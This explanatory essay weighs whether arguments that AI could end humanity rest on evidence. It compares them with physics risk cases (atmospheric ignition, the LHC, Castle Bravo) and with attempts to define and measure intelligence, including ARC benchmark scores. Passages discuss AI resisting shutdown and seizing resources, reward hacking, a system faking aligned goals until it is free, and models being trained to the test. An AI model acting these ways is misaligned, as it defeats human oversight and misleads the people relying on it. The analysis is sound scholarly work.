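# Do AI doom arguments rest on settled science or on speculation?

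## The argument that AI could end humanity, and what would settle it

The AI doom argument is that artificial intelligence more capable than humans would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) traces the idea to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

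The subject reached the front pages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scientists at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI publicly backed him. Other scientists answered that such warnings are not science. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it.

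The argument that AI could end humanity is a chain of claims, some considerably stronger than others, though both the people who make it and the people who object to it treat it as a single claim.

### The six premises

1. People can build general intelligence: a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The usual name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), though nobody has found a definition that everyone accepts.
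2. Machine intelligence can go far beyond the human level, to superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
3. It could get there quickly, perhaps because AI systems would themselves build better AI systems.
4. Its goals may not be ours.
5. It could turn intelligence into physical power, over laboratories, factories, energy or weapons.
6. People would not stop it in time.

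In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts sets out the same case in three steps before criticizing it: superhuman systems will pursue goals, those goals will be disastrous by human standards, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. In this version, superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, or it might gradually gather power and resources because it is better than people at getting them. The conclusion could therefore hold even if premise 3 is false, although a slow rise would give people more time and make premise 6 harder to defend. Premise 2 could also be weakened, since Grace allows that minds only slightly more capable than ours may be able to come up with very destructive ideas.

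The six premises are less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If someone gives each premise a probability of 90 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all six is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 1.6 percent. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) that multiplying such guesses can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. They surely are linked here. A very fast rise to superintelligence would make it more likely both that the machine gains physical power and that people react too late. Anyone who rates premise 6 as things stand today, rather than in a world where the first five premises have come true, will get a figure that is too low.

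The six premises also don't cover every way advanced AI could create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to dangerous technologies. He thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the whole risk because a rogue machine seems implausible, as many people do. If he is right, the danger could be real even if premise 4 is false.

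### Bostrom's two theses

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought these premises together for a wide public. He argued that once machines reached roughly the human level, superintelligence would most likely follow surprisingly soon, that it would be very hard to control, and that it could take over the world to reach its goals. In his argument, the machine need not hate people to do this. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had laid the groundwork by arguing for two theses about intelligence and motivation.

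The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" here means independent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines. On this view, more intelligence would give the AI better ways of counting but no reason to wonder whether the count was worth having.

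Some philosophers would reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp moral truths and be moved by them to act well. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist, a system might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to understand them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physically possible machines. These arguments concern only what is possible, and Bostrom himself notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a machine any goal one likes. The thesis removes one reason for comfort, the hope that intelligence automatically brings wisdom, but it provides no estimate of which goals real machines will have.

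Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals call for the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips cannot be perfectly sure, after making them, that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it uses extra resources to check, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before. But as long as checking doesn't interfere with anything it values and it has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop and has a reason to acquire whatever further checking requires.

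The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could be indifferent to people. If the convergence thesis also holds, such a machine would compete with people for matter and energy and have a motive to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. This is how Bostrom gets from premise 4 to the struggle in premises 5 and 6.

Bostrom's argument is more hedged than many retellings of it. He notes that the benefits of more intelligence don't always outweigh its drawbacks, citing the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. His case for unlimited resource-gathering applies mainly to a single superintelligence without serious rivals. He concedes that rivals would complicate its strategy in ways nobody yet fully understands. A motive to gather resources also doesn't give an AI the means to do so. *How would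 AI kill all humans?*, a September 2026 commentary from CNA, argues that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power, since turning the planet into paperclip factories would take planning permission and opponents would go to court. A defender would say that a superintelligence need not apply for permission, but that reply assumes premise 5, which neither of Bostrom's theses proves.

Grace's deeper objection is that useful systems need not be utility maximisers. Convergence is most alarming for a maximiser, which always takes whichever action scores highest on one fixed measure. A thermostat also pushes toward a goal, but it does not gather resources to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace sees a large space of useful systems between the thermostat and the perfect maximiser, which no physical machine can be because the computation is intractable. Her example is a robot that tidies a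 house using a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes. It would do its job reliably without looking for strange new routes to a tidy house. She grants that customers will pay for machines that can take a broad aim and work out the steps alone, which creates pressure to build systems closer to maximisers. How far that pressure will move them, and how far they would have to move before becoming dangerous, are empirical questions that the abstract argument cannot answer.

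### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Bostrom's paper dates from before deep learning came to dominate the field, and the change of method matters for premise 4. Programmers now train an AI model by adjusting the numerical weights of a large neural network until it makes fewer errors on data, rather than typing goals into it.

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic. Words or pictures go in as lists of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (for instance, turning anything below zero into zero) and passes the answer to the next layer. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. To train a language model, engineers feed it a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. Say the text runs "the cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the untrained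 model gives "mat" a probability of one in 10,000. A formula turns this into a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, which comes to about 9.2. Had the model given "mat" an even chance, the penalty would have been about 0.7. An algorithm then works out for every weight how a slight change would affect the penalty, and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in penalty per unit of change in the weight)

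The process repeats with the next stretch of text, and so on through trillions of words. In later rounds the engineers score whole answers or finished tasks, and the same kind of adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training produces a file of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions of them or more in the largest models. Developers can look at every weight. Reading out a trillion of them at one per second would take nearly 32,000 years, but the bigger obstacle is that no single weight stands for "be honest" or "win at any price". Each weight takes part in many different calculations, and its effect depends on the values of the others, so the model's behaviour depends on combinations of weights. Researchers have traced some of these combinations, but nobody can yet work out from a large model's weights what it will do in a new situation. Developers find out by running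 the model, and their tests cover only the situations they thought to try.

Training also reinforces what engineers measure, which may differ from what they want. Brookings describes an agent in a computer racing game whose developers trained it to collect as many points as possible, assuming that points meant winning. It learned to go in circles collecting points instead of rushing to the finish. People have already seen misalignment in this modest sense, where an AI system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend.

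It is much less clear whether the gap would be deadly in a far more capable system. Grace calls the distance between human goals and trained goals *d* and asks how small it has to be. She argues that it need not be zero, since humans differ from one another too. An older argument held that human values are fragile, so leaving out a single component, such as boredom, might make the machine's ideal future one pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but an image model trained on photographs almost never does. Forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake people make when they try to write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now.

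She acknowledges a gap in her answer. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own, in which case *d* could be almost anything. Nobody can determine a system's goals from its weights, so good behaviour in tests is consistent with both her answer and this possibility. Much of the disagreement over premise 4 is about how likely training is to produce such a deceptive system.

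### Four grades of evidence

"Science or speculation" is too coarse a choice for claims as mixed as these. Four grades do better.

A claim is settled if it follows from well-tested theory or if repeated measurements have given the same result. For example, physics predicts that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, and measurements confirm it. A claim is supported if evidence backs it but someone has to extrapolate from that evidence. A carmaker that promises ten years without rust on a two-year-old model is extrapolating from salt-spray tests and the record of earlier models. A claim is contested if informed people read the evidence differently, as economists do over whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A claim is untested if no observation yet bears on it, such as a guess about what is in a locked box that nobody has opened, lifted or found any record of.

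The argument that AI could end humanity may be right. Calling it unsettled describes the state of the evidence and does not mean it is false; an unsettled claim can still be probable. Someone who insists that AI could not end humanity is also making a claim, with no more evidence to support it. People can decline to believe the argument without any evidence, but they need some to assert that it is false.

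Sceptics about AI doom sometimes go beyond doubting the argument and assert the opposite. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind, but relies on researchers at the think tank RAND, whom it quotes as accepting that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal technician, and that language models no longer showed the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023. It did have evidence for doubt, including a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, but the survey recorded opinions about one method at one date. By September 2026 the L.A. Times was covering a dispute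 over whether OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a longstanding question about the equations of fluid flow, or had taken the work of mathematicians who used its products, which OpenAI denied. Whoever is right, Brookings's claims from mid-2025 need newer evidence.

For several of the premises, we can say in advance what evidence would make them more or less likely. Davila Montenegro writes that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and explain which observations would change it. Grace does this for her own objections. If useful machines need not be single-minded maximisers, the economy should fill up with AI systems that trade shares or direct traffic and show no desire to control anything else. We should also not see incoherent systems make themselves more coherent, or training runs produce agents that their makers did not expect. If human-like goals are easy to learn,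 a system trained to care about what a particular person cares about should be hard to distinguish from that person. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false, so some of the premises can meet Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability.

Evidence is much harder to get for the later premises of the argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AFP in a report carried by Prothom Alo that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably could not give all the right answers. That is a fair reason not to expect a detailed scenario from people who fear superintelligence, but it also means that refuting any one scenario does not remove the fear. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scripps News that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence may be enough for a debate, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence.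 Nobody can release a superintelligence to find out whether people would stop it, so evidence on premises 5 and 6 has to come from the parts that people can safely examine, such as how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen, and from calculation where the theory is good enough.

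## How physics settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Scientists have already settled one claim that a new machine might end the world. During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might start nuclear fusion in the air. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion joins light nuclei and requires enormous temperatures because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread around the planet.

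Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, though other accounts place the scare in 1942. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory group, later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute", and he found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's calculations.

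Before the first test in July 1945, the scientists had calculations indicating that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In arguments about AI, people now sometimes retell the story as a gamble in which the scientists tested the bomb without knowing whether everyone would die. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that part of the story "entirely false". But Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the July test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists' conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. By his account, the claim that the air would not burn was supported in July 1945 and became settled later.

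### The energy budget of burning air

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946. They asked whether a region of burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it to radiation. If so, the fire would spread; otherwise it would go out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated it. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction, even at energies where electrical repulsion would normally keep the nuclei apart. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (a chemical reaction typically releases a few electronvolts) and that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

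The losses come from electrons. Fast nuclei knock into the electrons around them and speed them up. When an electron then swerves past a nucleus, it gives off radiation, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The energy it carries away can no longer heat the next patch of air. The physicists compared the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

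A factor above 1 means the fire dies out. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, even with the exaggerated reaction rate. But it shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, and the three physicists found this decline disquieting.

They had two reasons not to worry about so thin a margin. First, only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then under consideration, could heat enough air to that temperature. Second, a large fire would lose additional energy through Compton scattering, in which radiation crossing a wide region of hot air collides with electrons and takes energy from them on its way out. The three also considered steam rising from a heated ocean, which would add hydrogen to the air, and found that the hydrogen's reactions with nitrogen would not significantly change the result.

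Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open a distant chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed. They added that even a fire that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called for more work. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent mentions these reservations but judges that their report "fairly definitively refuted the possibility".

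In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to set off a self-spreading nuclear explosion on Earth. They found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one under any circumstances. To make the oceans burn, someone would have to raise their content of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, about twentyfold and then set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. By 1979, the nuclear powers had exploded bombs thousands of times more powerful than the first without igniting the air. The claim that a bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere is settled because well-tested theory, a second calculation and experience all agree.

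### The three-in-a-million figure

The probability of three in a million that often appears in retellings comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was lower than that. According to Nautilus, it is doubtful how much of her interview with Compton took place, since many of its quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

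Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the number. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, which do not yield a probability. A 2025 news report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives a different figure, one in three million, which is nine times smaller. There is no good basis for citing either version as the result of a calculation.

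### Cosmic rays and the collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light, raised a harder problem because it was built to explore physics that nobody fully understood. Some people feared it would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

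CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), commissioned a safety review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the air with more energy than the LHC can produce. Measurements imply that about 250,000 of these higher-energy particles strike the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the much larger Sun about a billion.

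This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to remain inside the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues argued that tiny black holes would not destroy the Earth. Theory predicts that they evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that physicists broadly accept but have never directly observed. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun, which have both survived, would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. If they were stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still have stopped them, because these stars are extremely dense. Any black hole able to consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would have destroyed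 such stars long ago, but astronomers still see them.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that CERN oversold this reasoning. The calculation relied on eight white dwarfs, yet CERN's Scientific Policy Committee spoke of "proof". Eight stars are a smaller base than the huge cosmic-ray totals suggest, but they avoid a problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so its survival alone cannot show that such collisions are safe. Astronomers would still be here if a distant white dwarf had been destroyed.

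The safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States, had overlooked that problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

### Castle Bravo and the chance of a mistake

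On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the lab's scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died.

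Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation false. According to that explanation, the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, in which fast neutrons split it and release tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that serves as fusion fuel. This seems plausible because physicists had barely studied the reaction before the test and raised their estimate of its likelihood more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But simulations with modern codes at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 added little to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and concede that the real reason may never be fully understood.

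Some of the world's best-equipped physicists were wrong by a factor of about two, and for decades many experts were also wrong about why. That error is larger than the thinnest margin in LA-602. The conclusion that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere still holds, because that margin applied only at temperatures no bomb could reach and was calculated with an exaggerated reaction rate. But the error shows why Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were right to exaggerate the rate.

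The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford worked out what such mistakes mean for very small risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used Castle Bravo as an example of a faulty model, with the lithium explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected. Their formula is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can provide only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument has a serious flaw.

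Suppose a safety report arrives at a risk of one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you give it one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and you think that even then the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. The sum is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the calculated risk further would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the LHC review, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that someone has made a mistake is far greater than that. The formula also applies to Bethe's "simply impossible", which sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged.

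A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. They also count about 30 steps in one argument for the safety of the Brookhaven collider. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

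The method's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is mostly guesswork. If people can make up that number, they could use the formula to justify forbidding almost anything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause catastrophe than not dropping it. For risks with a plausible mechanism, they recommend adding independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. The LHC review did this for black holes, using separate arguments based on evaporation, electric charge and the survival of white dwarfs.

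### What is missing for AI

LA-602 compared two quantities to determine whether the atmosphere could ignite. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, because there are no agreed equations for what goals a future system will have or how much power it could gain.

There is also no natural experiment for superintelligence like the one cosmic rays provided. Astronomers can count white dwarfs that survived them, but nobody has a record of superintelligences that appeared elsewhere and did no harm. The nearest precedent is the rise of humans over other animals, which is a single case and harmed many other species.

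Nobody can list every way an AI might do harm, either, because it might act through a pathogen, a cyberattack, a war between people or something nobody has thought of. Physicists could list the reactions that might ignite the atmosphere and check them, because the fire had to spread by fusion.

The formula for P(X) allows for the chance that an argument is flawed, which raises extremely low risk estimates, such as one in a billion, and lowers extremely high ones, such as 99.9 percent. It makes little difference to the middling percentages that many AI researchers give, which are mostly judgements rather than results of a calculation like the ones for the bomb or the collider. In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students at MIT called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", their name for the probability of losing control of a superintelligence.

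*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using rough probabilities anyway. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements when doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a good reason to take warnings about AI seriously before anyone can calculate the risk. But the comparison is limited, because the *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI researchers have no earlier superintelligence to study.

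## Attempts to define and measure general intelligence

The physicists at Los Alamos could check Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere because energy has an exact definition and a unit. Intelligence has neither, yet the first premise of the doom argument is that people can build general intelligence. If "general intelligence" has no clear meaning, that premise is neither true nor false, and the argument can't support its conclusion.

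### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what the definitions had in common. They arrived at one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. The wide range distinguishes general intelligence from skill at a single task. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still play well, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

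They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which could be any game, puzzle or world that answers actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
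- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ is the resulting intelligence score.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly and the player guesses the number of heads each time. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the available prizes for the whole game add up to 1, this policy has a V of 0.5. With biased coins, an agent that notices the bias and changes its guess will earn more than one that keeps guessing one, so its combined score for the two games will be higher.

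There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and continues with 58, but we think it more intelligent to bet on the simple rule.

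The formula shows that general intelligence can be defined precisely without mentioning humans. But it can't be used to measure anything exactly, because K is not computable. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to try all the shorter ones, and no general method can identify which of those run forever. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to get around this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they concede that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

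The other, worse defect is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in mathematical terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it. For many purposes this hardly matters, since switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But in this formula each additional bit halves a world's weight, so a difference of 100 bits can make a world that dominated the score contribute almost nothing.

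Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of machine. On some machines, the simplest world by far is one where a particular first action brings the maximum reward for ever and any other brings nothing. If this world gets 99.9 percent of the total weight, every agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is in the remaining worlds. With a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing can come out almost at the top, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score, can come out almost at the bottom. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

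Most people would call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a rule that picks out the natural ones. Even a sensible machine weights environments oddly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

Hutter thus helped to show that his own measure gives no objective ranking. The one-sentence definition is still usable, since people can agree that Kasparov copes with more situations than Deep Blue without agreeing on how much weight each situation deserves. But there is no accepted scale on which an AI could be "a thousand times more intelligent than a human".

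### No free lunch

The usual mathematical argument against generality is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. According to the theorem, every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, if each of three days is either sunny or wet, there are eight possible weather records. Two of them begin with two sunny days, and one of those ends with sun and the other with rain. A forecaster who predicts that the third day will be like the second is right in one case and wrong in the other, and so is a forecaster who predicts a change. The same is true however the record begins, so over all eight records, every rule for forecasting the third day is right half the time.

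Real weather does not produce all eight records equally often. If the weather matches the previous day's 70 percent of the time, predicting "same again" will be right that often. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and in almost all of them the past is no guide to the future. In our world, objects persist and causes have regular effects, so a method that exploits these regularities can do well at many tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify their weights. That is a fair complaint about the formula, but the case for generality doesn't depend on it, since people learn calculus and chess with brains that evolved long before either existed.

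The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a mind that is best at everything. A forecaster who beats chance where the weather follows regular patterns must do worse than chance in some other possible climate, so any real system is general only across some set of problems.

Two of the best-known people in AI disagreed in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that the phrase means human-level intelligence, which only appears general. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Hassabis accused him of a category error.

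LeCun is right if "general" means able to solve every possible problem, which no human can do. But the first premise requires only a machine that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. If human intelligence is a set of specialised skills that merely looks general, a machine with the same skills would satisfy the premise, and his objection would apply only to the word "general".

The two men were closer on the facts. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that later in the year Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. His colleague Oriol Vinyals said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, but he still found them unable to learn from experience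 or produce real breakthroughs.

### Learning speed and the ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, someone who learns to play decent chess in a week is more intelligent than someone who needs a year to do so. A program that has played millions of games may play far better than either and still be less intelligent.

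He built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. Nobody tells the player the controls, the rules or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it.

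The scores below come from that paper, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and, for GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The contest entries had to run on limited computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the commercial models.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
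|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
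| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

In March 2026 there was good evidence that machines could not learn an unfamiliar game, but it no longer held by September. However, a rising score can mean that models learn better in general, or that developers have prepared them for this kind of test. The foundation itself suspects that preparation contributed to scores on the first two versions. While solving puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in its input to the colours that ARC uses without being told the mapping, probably because its training data included ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results.

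A similar doubt applies to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on this kind of game, although they can't establish what Anthropic did.

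### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 is not the share of games that a model finishes. The foundation counts the actions a model takes on each level and compares them with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

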